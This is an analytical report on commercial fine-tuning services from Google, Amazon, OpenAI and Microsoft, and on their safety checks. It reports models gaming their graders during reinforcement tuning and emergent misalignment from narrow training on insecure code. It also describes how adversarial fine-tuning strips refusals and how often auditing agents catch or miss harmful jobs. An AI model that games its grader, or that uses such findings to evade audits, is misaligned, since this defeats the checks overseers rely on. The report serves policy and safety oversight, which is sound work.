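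How far small models lag behind larger ones also varies by ability. Haiku 4.5 caught up with Sonnet 4 in coding within months, while Haiku 5.5 is still far behind Sonnet 5.5 in multi-stage hacking. A single ranking of models by size or price doesn't show this variation. A small model could be poor at hacking but surprisingly good at helping with a biological weapon.

A fixed capability test deals with this directly. The developer decides in advance how much help with a serious harm would be too much, and stops offering self-serve tuning of any model that reaches that level, even if it sells better models. Anthropic already classifies models in a similar way under its safety framework. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, for example, separates the ability to help make known chemical and biological weapons from the ability to help make new ones. For decisions about tuning, the test has to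 measure the model without its refusals, since customers might remove them. It also needs some margin, because tuning can improve a model's abilities as well as weaken its safeguards.

A model's rank is still useful alongside the test. Capability tests can miss dangers, and a developer knows least about its newest and strongest model. If it waits to offer fine-tuning until a model is well below the frontier, months of real use of stronger models may have exposed what the tests missed. A developer that relied on the test alone could let customers tune its best model on release day, when a mistake in the test would do the most harm.

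## Google and Amazon offer fine-tuning close to their strongest models

Google and Amazon have both let customers train their strongest models or ones close to them, which Anthropic has never publicly offered. In 2025, Google let customers tune its flagship, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Amazon began selling access to unfinished versions of its Nova models. By late November 2026, Google no longer offered tuning of its best models. Customers could tune Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent and capable model, but nothing in the newer Gemini 4 family.

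### From Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro

Google Cloud sells Gemini tuning on a platform it called Vertex AI until April 2026 and now calls Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Gemini's Flash models are faster and cheaper, and its Pro models are stronger. Around mid-2025, customers could tune only 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite, according to an unofficial copy of Google's guide, *About supervised fine tuning for Gemini models*. Google later added 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Pro.

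By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, listed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as tunable. The OpenAI and Anthropic models on the same list were older or smaller than those companies' best. Google's customers did not have to apply, and every project on the platform could run at least one tuning job at a time by default. Customers could tune Gemini 2.5 Flash on up to 10 million text examples, a thousand times the limit for Claude 3 Haiku.

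### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Customers who built on 2.5 Pro soon had to plan for its shutdown. In spring 2026, someone running a production service on a tuned version asked what to move to in a Google forum thread, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*. Google planned to shut down 2.5 Pro on 17 June and did not yet offer supervised tuning for any Gemini 3 model. Another thread, *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, gives the shutdown date as 17 October and includes another question about a Pro replacement.

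Google opened tuning for Gemini 3, but only for its Flash models. The dates below, from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), are for supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | General release | Tuning preview | General release of tuning | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 May | 20 May | 19 October | 165 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | 22 June | 19 October | 153 days |
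| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 July | None announced | 19 October | 90 days |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | None announced | 20 November | 79 days |

Google did not offer tuning for 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash. As of 23 November, it had not announced tuning for any Gemini 3 Pro model or for any of the four Gemini 4 models it had released since 13 October. If it shut down 2.5 Pro on schedule, customers have been unable to tune any Gemini Pro model since.

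The tunable models are still strong. Google Cloud describes 3.5 Flash as having "near-Pro intelligence". Google also made 3.8 Flash the default model for CodeMender, its tool that finds security flaws in software and runs trial attacks to confirm they are real. A model that can do this has some of the hacking ability that makes refusals important.

Google gives no reason in the release notes for leaving out its best models. It may, sensibly, be waiting to see how customers use them first. When 3.8 Flash became tunable, it had been public for 11 weeks and Gemini 4 for five. But Google opened a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning for 3.5 Flash after only 27 days, so it does not seem to have a fixed waiting period. The reasons may also be more ordinary. Gemini 3.1 Pro still had "preview" in its name in November, and Google may find it cheaper to support tuning on smaller models.

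### What Google's tuning changes

Google's service leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. The usual method is LoRA, which Google uses for reinforcement fine-tuning. Suppose one layer of a model has a table of weights *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA trains two much thinner tables, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns, and the tuned model uses

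W′ = W + BA

If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 8, the original table has about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. These figures are illustrative, because Google does not publish Gemini's dimensions. Google lets customers choose an "adapter size", probably *r*, of up to 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Adapters take little compute to train, and Google can run them on the same systems that serve the ordinary model. But they do little to protect refusals if refusals are as easy to overwrite as *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* suggests. Changing a model's habits may require changing far fewer parameters than teaching it a new subject.

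Besides supervised fine-tuning, Google offers preference tuning, in which each example has a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. Training makes the model more likely to give the better answer and less likely to give the other. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends supervised tuning on the better answers before preference tuning. An insurer might use preference tuning to get the model to write letters in a tone its managers like but can't define.

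Reinforcement fine-tuning is available only for 3.5 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. The customer can combine up to 16 graders, each with its own weight, so the insurer could make the right category count for more than a good explanation.

Reinforcement tuning matters most for hard tasks because it trains the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Supervised tuning trains only the answers, and Google has advised customers to turn reasoning off or down to the minimum for tuned tasks. 3.8 Flash is the strongest Gemini model that customers can tune, but those who want to improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement tuning have to use 3.5 Flash.

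### What Google checks

Google's tuning is self-serve. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* has customers choose a model, upload a file of examples and press a button, with no approval step.

Google is much less clear about what it checks. OpenAI and Microsoft both describe scanning the training data and testing the tuned model for harmful replies. Google Cloud mentions neither check in its tuning overview or its guides to preference and reinforcement tuning. It does offer an automatic evaluation, but this is optional and scores whatever the customer cares about, such as fluency.

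Google may well run checks that it doesn't describe there. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Gemini tuning had safety mitigations, but it cited a page on Google's safety settings, which are filters. A filter can block a harmful reply, but that doesn't show that a tuned model still refuses harmful requests.

Checking the training data would also catch fewer problems in reinforcement fine-tuning, because what the model learns depends on the grader. A host would have to examine the grader too, or test the finished model.

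Google keeps a host's usual powers once a model is in use. In November 2026, Google Cloud introduced labels that let a company with a Gemini-based app pass on an anonymous identifier for each user, so Google can act against one abuser without cutting off the app's other users. Google's terms also have a section for what it calls frontier models, linked to abuse monitoring. Google applies that section to Gemini 4 Neon but did not mention it when announcing tuning for 3.8 Flash.

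Google trained a version of this model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, for security work and supplies it only to customers on an approved list, yet it lets anyone tune the ordinary 3.8 Flash. A customer with a few hundred examples is unlikely to match Google's specialist training, but might still weaken the ordinary model's refusals to help with attacks. Unless Google has checks to prevent this, the approved list provides less protection than it appears to.

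### Nova Forge

Amazon lets customers intervene much earlier in training. Nova Forge, launched on 2 December 2025, gives them checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved partway through training. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) lists checkpoints from pre-training, an intermediate stage, and post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse some of them.

Amazon argues for starting early because a finished model is hard to steer towards a new field. AWS warned in its launch post that further training on a customer's data alone often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses basic abilities as it learns the new material. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports a milder version at the publisher Thomson Reuters, which began with simple LoRA tuning. Its models got better at the tasks they were trained for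 and worse at others.

Forge customers can reduce forgetting by mixing their data with data that Amazon has selected. If a fraction *λ* of the training examples comes from the customer, training lowers roughly

L = λ × L(customer) + (1 − λ) × L(Amazon)

where each *L* measures the model's average error on that data. With *λ* at 1, nothing in training rewards the model for keeping its old skills. A lower *λ* preserves more of them but teaches less of the new subject per example. A company that tunes an open-weight model usually can't do this as well, because it doesn't have the original training data.

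According to AWS News Blog's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), customers train a model on SageMaker AI, Amazon's machine-learning service, and then import it into Bedrock as a private model, which Amazon calls a "Novella". Customers can also use reinforcement fine-tuning and do the scoring in their own systems.

At launch, Forge covered unfinished versions of Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Pro, according to Briefly's *Amazon Has New Frontier AI Models*, a summary of a WIRED story. For ordinary fine-tuning on Bedrock, AWS lists Nova 2 Lite and several first-generation Nova models, including the original Nova Pro, but not Nova 2 Pro. Customers who want to customize Nova 2 Pro, the stronger of the two Nova 2 models, therefore seem to need Forge.

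Forge also gives customers new Nova models before they are widely available, according to AWS's user guide, *Amazon Nova Forge*. AWS therefore does not wait for public use to expose a model's problems before letting customers train it.

### Who uses Forge, and with what safeguards

CNBC reported that Nova Forge's price was $100,000 a year, in a story Lorica links to. At OpenAI's launch price for tuning GPT-4o, that would have paid for training on four billion tokens. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) names Cosine, Booking.com and the drug developer Nimbus Therapeutics as early customers. The price might suit a company like Cosine, which trained its coding assistant on billions of tokens, but it would make no sense for an insurer with thirty codes to teach.

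Amazon described Forge as generally available, which normally means that any customer can sign up. It is unclear whether Amazon vets them. The price keeps out casual users and probably means that Amazon knows its customers fairly well, but Amazon can't tell from a customer's payment what they intend to build.

Forge includes what Amazon calls a responsible AI toolkit, which customers can use to add their own safety guardrails and configure safety and content moderation settings. Configuring could include loosening these settings, but it is unclear how far Amazon allows this or whether customers need its approval first.

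Some customers have a good reason to want looser settings. Reddit used Forge to build a moderation model tailored to how its communities behave. Such a model has to process threats and abuse, so it would be useless if it refused to discuss them. According to Lorica, Reddit reports that the model misses fewer threats and does work that used to take several models. Lorica gives no figures, so the size of the gain is unknown. It is also unknown how much of the gain came from starting with an unfinished model, and Reddit might have got a similar result by fine-tuning a finished one.

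The early checkpoints raise a larger safety problem. Developers usually add refusals late in training, so a pre-training checkpoint may have few or none. The model's refusals then depend largely on the customer's training. Amazon's selected data could help if it includes examples of refusals, but Amazon would have to ensure customers use them.

### Two kinds of risk

Google lets many customers make shallow changes to a strong model, while Amazon lets fewer customers make much deeper changes. It is hard to say which adds more risk without testing Gemini 3.8 Flash and Nova 2 Pro with their refusals removed, since one company's second-best model may be more dangerous than another's best.

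The main risk of fine-tuning Gemini is probably that the model will stop refusing harmful requests. An adapter trained on a few hundred examples is unlikely to give 3.8 Flash much dangerous knowledge that it lacked, so Google's tests of the original model should remain a fair guide to what a tuned version can do, provided refusals didn't hide the model's abilities in those tests. The tests are a somewhat less reliable guide after reinforcement fine-tuning, which can make a model better at hard tasks.

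Amazon's tests of the original Nova model are less useful for models customized with Forge. Amazon sells Forge as a way to put specialist knowledge into a model, so the customer's version may have abilities that Nova never had. A drug company could legitimately train a model that knows far more chemistry than the one Amazon tested. That model would need new tests of what it can do as well as what it refuses to do, and few customers have the expertise to run them. Amazon could probably afford to run them itself, since customers pay $100,000 a year.

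Neither Google's tuning guides nor Amazon's launch notice for Forge cites a published risk assessment of customers' fine-tuned models. Both companies have safety frameworks and may have assessed these models privately or in other documents. But as with OpenAI's service, outsiders can't tell how often fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals.

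## Fine-tuning of GPT-5 by invitation, and access for vetted researchers

OpenAI let every paying customer fine-tune GPT-4o in 2024, but it was more selective about who could fine-tune its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Customers had to prove their identity to fine-tune the small o4-mini. They can fine-tune the much stronger GPT-5 only if Microsoft approves them.

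### From a trial to o4-mini

OpenAI announced its Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Research Program in December 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils reinforcement fine-tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains* describes the program, despite its name, as a trial for organisations with complex tasks that AI might help with. In an early demonstration, a fine-tuned version of o1-mini identified genes more accurately than the larger and more expensive o1, getting up to 45% right.

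OpenAI extended the method to o4-mini in May 2025. OpenAI's Karan_Sharma told developers in a forum post, *Fine-tuning updates*, that verified organisations could start using it that day.

OpenAI had introduced verification a month earlier. An organisation needed a valid government-issued ID from a country supported by OpenAI's API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). By November 2026, some products required a physical ID and perhaps a selfie, some required business documents, and some required both, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. The business review could cover a company's registration, tax records and intended use of OpenAI, and might include risk screening. One person could verify only one account or organisation.

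This put access to o4-mini fine-tuning between vetted and self-serve. OpenAI knew who the customer was, but a verified customer could start a job without anyone at OpenAI approving the project. One developer in the forum thread wanted the feature but thought handing over a government ID was too risky.

VentureBeat listed the gains that OpenAI's early customers reported:

| Customer | Task | Reported result |
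|---|---|---|
| Accordance | Tax analysis | 39% improvement in accuracy |
| Ambience Healthcare | Assigning medical codes | 12 points above physicians |
| Harvey | Extracting legal citations | F1 score up 20% |
| Milo | Scheduling | 25 points better in complex cases |
| Runloop | Writing code for Stripe's payment service | 12% improvement |
| SafetyKit | Content moderation | F1 score up from 86% to 90% |

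Only SafetyKit's result gives both a starting and a finishing score. Ambience's compares the tuned model with doctors, so it doesn't show how much the tuning contributed. OpenAI also chose which customers to highlight. TensorZero, which makes software for building on language models, describes a separate test on data extraction, coding and customer service in *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* It called the results "complicated" and put the cost at 100 to 700 times that of supervised fine-tuning.

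The successes all involve tasks that a grader can check fairly reliably. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* sorts early projects into writing code that must pass tests, extracting facts into a fixed format, and applying complicated rules. The insurer's thirty codes would fit too, and at $100 an hour, a four-hour job would cost it $400. That price excludes hardly anyone, so the identity check was the main barrier to entry.

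### GPT-5 at Microsoft

Microsoft began offering fine-tuning of GPT-5 in late 2025 as a private preview, with access on request. *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025* (AliciaFrame, 2025) describes a form of reinforcement fine-tuning in which the model can use the customer's own tools while it reasons. An insurer's model, for example, could look up a policy in the company database before choosing a code, and training would reinforce the lookups that led to right answers.

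On 30 May 2026, Microsoft moved the service from preview to "gated GA" (general availability) (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft would support the service for production use and make firmer commitments on compliance and reliability, but customers still needed approval.

Microsoft's announcement tells customers to request access through the model catalogue, while its guide to the service says access is by invitation only and refers interested customers to their Microsoft account team. Neither document says which organisations or purposes qualify, what Microsoft checks, or whether a rejected applicant can appeal.

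Microsoft does not give a reason for the restriction either. It may be worried about misuse, or it may lack the computing capacity and staff to support customers. The invitation rule is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous Microsoft thinks fine-tuning GPT-5 would be. The rule is still much stricter than the one OpenAI applied to GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 was almost ten months old when it reached gated general availability and the same announcement already used GPT-5.4 in a code sample.

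According to its guide, OpenAI offers reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini, on a service it has closed to new users. Microsoft's programme therefore seems to be the only public way to fine-tune GPT-5.

### How a job runs, and where the provider can stop it

Suppose Microsoft admits the insurer. The insurer uploads one file of letters for training and another for validation, to check progress on letters the model hasn't trained on. Each letter comes with its correct code in a separate field that the grader can read.

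The provider can stop the job at this stage if it finds harmful data. OpenAI's service automatically screens both files when the job starts. Microsoft also describes screening data before training, but its description covers GPT-4-generation models, so it is unclear which checks a GPT-5 job goes through.

The insurer also supplies a grader. Microsoft accepts a comparison with a fixed answer, a score from another AI model, a short Python program, or a combination. It was also privately testing graders that run on the customer's own server and send back a score. This would suit a company with confidential scoring rules, but it would weaken oversight because Microsoft would see only the scores, whereas it can read a Python program before training starts. Neither company's guide describes a safety check on the grader itself.

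Training then begins. Supervised fine-tuning lowers −log p(y | x) for an answer that the customer supplies. A common form of reinforcement fine-tuning instead lowers

L = −(r − b) × log p(y | x)

where y is one of several answers the model wrote for a letter, r is its score, and b is the average score of all the answers to that letter. If two of eight answers have the right code, b is 0.25. Training makes the two right answers more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the six wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, r − b is zero and the model learns nothing from that letter.

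Microsoft's service automatically tests the model on the validation letters at regular intervals. *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning* (GinaLee, 2025) presents these evaluations as a way to follow progress at each checkpoint. They measure whether the model gives the insurer the right codes, so a model that had also stopped refusing to help with weapons could get the same score.

The evaluations can show early that a model is gaming its grader. In its April advice on reinforcement fine-tuning, Microsoft (2026) tells customers to look at the answers as well as the scores, because scores can rise while quality falls. It also suggests giving partial credit for safety, but the customer decides whether to do so.

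Microsoft's automatic pause at $5,000 limits cost and is not a safety control. After the pause, the customer can deploy the latest checkpoint or resume training with no further spending limit. Microsoft's guide doesn't mention anyone reviewing the model before training resumes. A harmful job could also finish for much less than $5,000.

A safety test of the finished model is the provider's last chance to stop the job before anyone uses the model. OpenAI also screens the copy it saves when a customer pauses an o4-mini job, so pausing early doesn't get around the test. Under the process Microsoft published for GPT-4-generation models, Microsoft records only whether the model can be deployed and doesn't store training data for the evaluation. This protects the insurer's letters, but it leaves investigators with less evidence if a customer fails the test five times with slightly different data.

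### A matrix for access decisions

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) had already criticised developers for ad hoc and opaque access decisions. It pointed out that OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for who counted as trusted.

The proposed Access Assessment Matrix pairs styles of access, such as chat, fine-tuning, and inspecting or modifying the weights, with groups of users, such as the public, research organisations, governments and trusted evaluators. The developer tests what the model can do under each style of access, considers each group's skills, resources and goals, and commits in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing access.

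Take an invented applicant, a university toxicology lab that wants to tune GPT-5 to predict which candidate drugs will damage the liver. The project could save lives, but a model that is better at recognising poisonous molecules might also be better at designing them. A developer might fill in the matrix like this:

| Style of access | Any paying customer | Verified company | Toxicology lab | Government testers |
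|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tuning with a grader the provider can read | No | Low-risk tasks only | After a pilot | Yes |
| Tuning with a grader on the user's own server | No | No | No | Case by case |
| A copy of the weights | No | No | No | Case by case |

For the pilot, the provider would run one fine-tuning job on the lab's data and test whether the tuned model gave more help with chemical weapons than the original. If the difference was below a limit set in advance, the lab could use the model under close monitoring, an approach Kembery and Reed suggest where the evidence is unclear. The provider would also state what would end the lab's access, such as sharing its login or training for a different purpose.

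A developer using the matrix has to explain why the lab gets more access than a company and less than a government tester, but the explanation could still be wrong. The developer would refuse a start-up with the same project and equally good scientists because it falls into the "verified company" column, so the decision depends heavily on how the developer defines the groups. Kembery and Reed did not test the matrix on real decisions, and they expected it to be a significant challenge to predict what different malicious users could do.

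### What vetting can catch

Identity checks make it harder to sign up under a false name, and the rule of one organisation per person makes it harder for a banned customer to return. Both measures work less well against someone who pays an acquaintance to verify an account or registers a real company as a front. Asking applicants how they intend to use the model doesn't help if they lie convincingly.

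Vetting also happens before access begins, so it can't detect when an account later changes hands. A thief who steals an approved customer's login gets that customer's access. The provider therefore needs strong login security and must watch for unusual use, such as an insurer's account suddenly being used to train a model on chemistry.

An honest customer who weakens safeguards by accident, such as the insurer, would pass any identity check, and the provider can find the damage only by examining the tuned model.

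### Auditing the jobs

An AI agent could do some of that examination. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to a fine-tuning job's training data, the original model and the tuned model. The agent could question both models and run tests before giving the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits on each of eight deliberately harmful fine-tuned models and five made for innocent purposes. All the harmful models had got past OpenAI's existing checks.

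With its full set of tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That is useful because ordinary screening had missed these jobs, but the false-alarm rate is uncertain. It is based on one false alarm in 100 audits of benign models, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm, the agent detected only 6.2% of the harmful jobs.

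When misuse is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, ten of them malicious. At the reported rates, the agent would flag five or six of the malicious jobs and about 100 honest ones. Only about one flag in 19 would be correct, so the provider should have a person review flagged jobs before it refuses anyone.

Pooling several audits improved detection. With a simpler set of tools, a single agent caught 5.6% of harmful jobs with no false alarms. When another agent reviewed ten such audits and gave the final score, detection rose to 49.4%, still with no false alarms.

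Some of the innocent models also had real problems. One trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent or helpful. The study counted high risk scores for such models against the agent, but a provider would want to know about these problems. Auditing can therefore catch some unintended problems that vetting can't.

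Vetting in turn makes auditing more effective, because a customer who is caught has more to lose. Suppose each harmful job has a 56.2% chance of detection and the attempts are independent. A customer who can open a new account after every failure has an 82% chance of getting a harmful model through within three tries. That chance falls to 44% if the customer gets only one try because the first detection closes their only verified account.

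Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could still often evade the agent. They also tested only supervised fine-tuning, so the 56.2% figure may not apply to Microsoft's GPT-5 service. A newer model than Sonnet 4 would probably be a better auditor, though attackers will have better models too.

### Why researchers need access

Fine-tuning lets outside researchers find problems they would miss by prompting alone. One example is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces broad misbehaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in GPT-4o in early 2025. After they trained the model to write insecure code, it also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming.

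Egler and colleagues describe similar effects from training on bad advice. Training on insecure code written for educational purposes did not have these effects. The model may therefore be learning something about what kind of assistant it is supposed to be, as well as how to write code.

This matters for any company that sells fine-tuning, because a customer's data might look like a problem in only one small area and still change how the model behaves elsewhere. People outside OpenAI who had access to fine-tuning of a strong closed model discovered the effect, and OpenAI's researchers later investigated it too.

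Under an invitation-only rule, research like this needs the provider's permission. The auditing study also depended on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the researchers used to make harmful models on purpose. Schulman worked at Thinking Machines Lab and Carlini at Anthropic, both of which compete with OpenAI. A provider might hesitate over such an application even if it had nothing to hide, but its critics could then be unable to test its best models.

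OpenAI has run at least two programmes for outside researchers, but neither clearly gives them a way to fine-tune GPT-5. Its researcher access programme offers up to $1,000 in credits, with applications reviewed every three months. The credits cover only publicly available models, so they would not give a researcher access to the invitation-only GPT-5 service.

In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply to test its next frontier models before release (*Early access for safety testing*). Its *Early Access Terms* (2024) limit this access to safety research and allow the company to review prompts and answers. The terms cover API access to upcoming models such as o3-mini, but it is unclear whether any participant could fine-tune them.

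A fine-tuning programme for researchers would need different rules from a service for customers. OpenAI blocks tuned models that fail its safety test. This makes sense for customers, but it could stop researchers from studying the models that failed. Approved researchers could instead query a failed model on the provider's servers, with close monitoring and no permission to offer it to anyone else.

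### Small applicants

Vetting probably favours large firms. A bank or drug company is likely to have a Microsoft account team to ask about GPT-5, while a two-person start-up may not know whom to contact. Large firms also have registration papers, security staff and a reputation that makes approval easy to justify. Kembery and Reed warn that overly restrictive access could leave decisions about advanced AI in fewer hands.

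Automated checks can also exclude people for trivial reasons. On OpenAI's forum, the user ryanlldridge described failing verification after submitting a screen capture instead of a photo of a physical ID, after which the account showed that verification was no longer available. OpenAI says that its staff cannot manually override a result and that it won't give further details about a decision. Some applicants may be able to retry or appeal where OpenAI offers this.

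With published criteria, the start-up would know whether to apply and what to prepare, and outsiders could check whether similar applicants got similar answers. The criteria might help dishonest applicants write a convincing story, but a provider can explain what it requires without revealing how it detects fraud. A person reviewing an appeal would have fixed the screen-capture problem in minutes.

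Neither measure removes the cost of reviewing applications. If a careful review takes $2,000 of staff time, that is a minor expense when the customer will spend a million dollars, but it isn't worthwhile when the customer will spend $500. A provider that wants small customers will need a quick, standard review for low-risk work, such as sorting an insurer's letters, so that its specialists have time for applicants like the toxicology lab.

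## OpenAI closes its self-serve fine-tuning service

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was closing self-serve fine-tuning, which it had opened to all of them in August 2023. It explained by email that newer models had made most fine-tuning unnecessary. OpenAI did not mention safety in the parts of the email that recipients and journalists have made public.

### The timetable

OpenAI is closing the service in stages, starting with organisations that had never used it. The table combines the fine-tuning timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations* with the dates when the company retires tuned models.

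| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | New training jobs for organisations that had never run one |
| 2 July 2026 | New jobs for organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| 6 January 2027 | New jobs for everyone |
| 14 January 2027 | Tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |

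The July rule let customers keep access only if they had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, a period that went back only to 3 May. An insurer that ran its tuned model on its daily post kept its access, while a tax adviser who used one only in the spring filing season and stopped in April lost it.

OpenAI promised in May that tuned models would keep working until it deprecated their base models. The wording was confusing because OpenAI defined a model as "deprecated" as soon as it announced the model's retirement. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) points out that tuned models still worked months after such an announcement. In practice, OpenAI switches off a tuned model on the same day as its base.

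The October shutdown included o4-mini, the only model OpenAI offered for reinforcement fine-tuning. That presumably ended the method on OpenAI's platform ten weeks before the official last day for new jobs.

OpenAI added the final row of the table on 14 October. A week earlier, Digital Matters had counted roughly ten weeks after the October shutdown for customers to retrain their models on a supported base. The new notice made retraining nearly pointless. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), customers have no OpenAI base left to retrain on, and a model trained on the last day of the service will work for about a week. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) still listed the January date on 4 December.

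OpenAI also gave customers only three months' notice for these four models and did not explain why. It promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. A safety concern may therefore have been the reason, but it would be weak evidence about fine-tuning because OpenAI is retiring the ordinary versions on the same day.

### A service already out of date

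By spring 2026, customers could no longer fine-tune anything close to OpenAI's best model. OpenAI listed the GPT-4.1 family for training on text, a 2024 version of GPT-4o for training on images, and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini dated from April 2025. OpenAI had since released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5. According to its *Changelog* (2026), GPT-5.5 came out on 24 April, 13 days before the closure began. In August 2024, by contrast, customers could fine-tune a version of GPT-4o that was two weeks old.

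*Introducing AgentKit* (2025) described a private trial of reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, which OpenAI was refining with dozens of customers "before wider release". When OpenAI announced the closure seven months later, GPT-5 was still not on the public list of models that customers could fine-tune, although Microsoft let some approved customers tune it. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and any tuned versions of it on 11 December 2026.

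OpenAI also did not offer fine-tuning for two small models it released in March 2026, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano. Both were meant for simple, high-volume work, where fine-tuning a small model tends to be worthwhile.

### OpenAI's stated reason

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email, in which OpenAI wrote that models such as GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier ones at following instructions and formats. OpenAI said it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning because "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster."

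The closure was a major reversal for OpenAI. In April 2024, the company had predicted that the vast majority of organisations would eventually have customised models. In a 2025 report for businesses, it compared an ordinary GPT model to an off-the-rack suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

The reason is still plausible. Early customers tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German or keep to a format, and a current model will usually do both when asked. The claim about cost is harder to judge, because OpenAI still tells developers that tuned models can save money and time at scale by working with shorter prompts. Both statements can be true for different customers. Tuning has an upfront cost *F*, and it pays for itself only if

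N × (u − t) > F

where *N* is the number of requests the customer makes before the model retires, *u* is the cost of a request to an untuned model and *t* is the cost of a request to the tuned one.

Suppose the insurer spends $5,000 on preparing data, training and testing. Sorting a letter costs 0.15 cents with a long prompt and 0.05 cents with the tuned model, so the insurer breaks even after five million letters, or 500 days at 10,000 letters a day. GPT-4.1 will have lasted 640 days from its version date to its shutdown, so the insurer would have had to start using the tuned model within the first 140 days to recover the $5,000.

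A price cut for new models can eliminate the saving. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model at the time, by 80%. The same percentage cut would lower the insurer's cost per letter with an untuned model to 0.03 cents, less than the tuned model costs to run. However, a lower price per token does not guarantee a lower bill. Digital Matters reports that GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's recommended replacement for the models it retires in January, costs less per token than any of them but reasons before answering by default, which can raise the bill and slow the reply.

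The fall in demand that OpenAI cites may have come partly from its own choice of models, because it had not kept the fine-tuning service up to date. In April 2026 a customer could compare a well-prompted GPT-5.5 with a tuned GPT-4.1, and the newer model may often have performed better. Nobody outside a private trial could find out whether a tuned GPT-5.5 would have done better still. OpenAI has not published usage figures that would help show how much of the decline came from the choice of models.

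Some customers still wanted fine-tuning. Before the closure, Microsoft extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its existing customers and reported that hundreds of them had run trillions of tokens through tuned versions. That suggests a fairly small group of heavy users. OpenAI's reason is probably true of most customers, but not all.

### Other explanations

In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer guessed that the company had given up on tuning until new data centres gave it processing power to spare. In another thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, someone suggested that it wanted to save money. Running thousands of little-used custom models is probably less efficient than running one popular model, but OpenAI has not said what the service costs, so both explanations are conjecture. Three weeks before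 the closure, Microsoft made o4-mini training available from more than 13 cloud regions at lower prices. Hosted tuning evidently still made sense for Microsoft, although its costs may be quite different from OpenAI's.

There is better evidence that OpenAI was simplifying its products. On 3 June it announced that it would discontinue reusable prompts, its Evals service for testing models, and Agent Builder, an eight-month-old visual tool for designing AI agents. In April it had said it was retiring old models partly to make it easier for developers to choose among them. Fine-tuning makes such simplification harder because customers' tuned models depend on older base models. This evidence is circumstantial, but the timing is consistent with it.

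Misuse risk was probably not OpenAI's main reason for closing the service, though it may have been a factor because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. OpenAI gave active customers eight more months of training without a new identity check or a review of their purposes. It also ended fine-tuning for small and large models alike. A company worried mainly about dangerous capabilities could have kept offering fine-tuning for GPT-4.1 nano or a successor, much as Anthropic offered it only for its smallest model.

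Safety concerns could have contributed earlier. If OpenAI kept GPT-5 off the public list because it feared what customers might do with a tuned version, that decision would have helped make the service obsolete. This is also conjecture, and OpenAI's only public comment, that it was refining the method, sounds more like a concern about quality.

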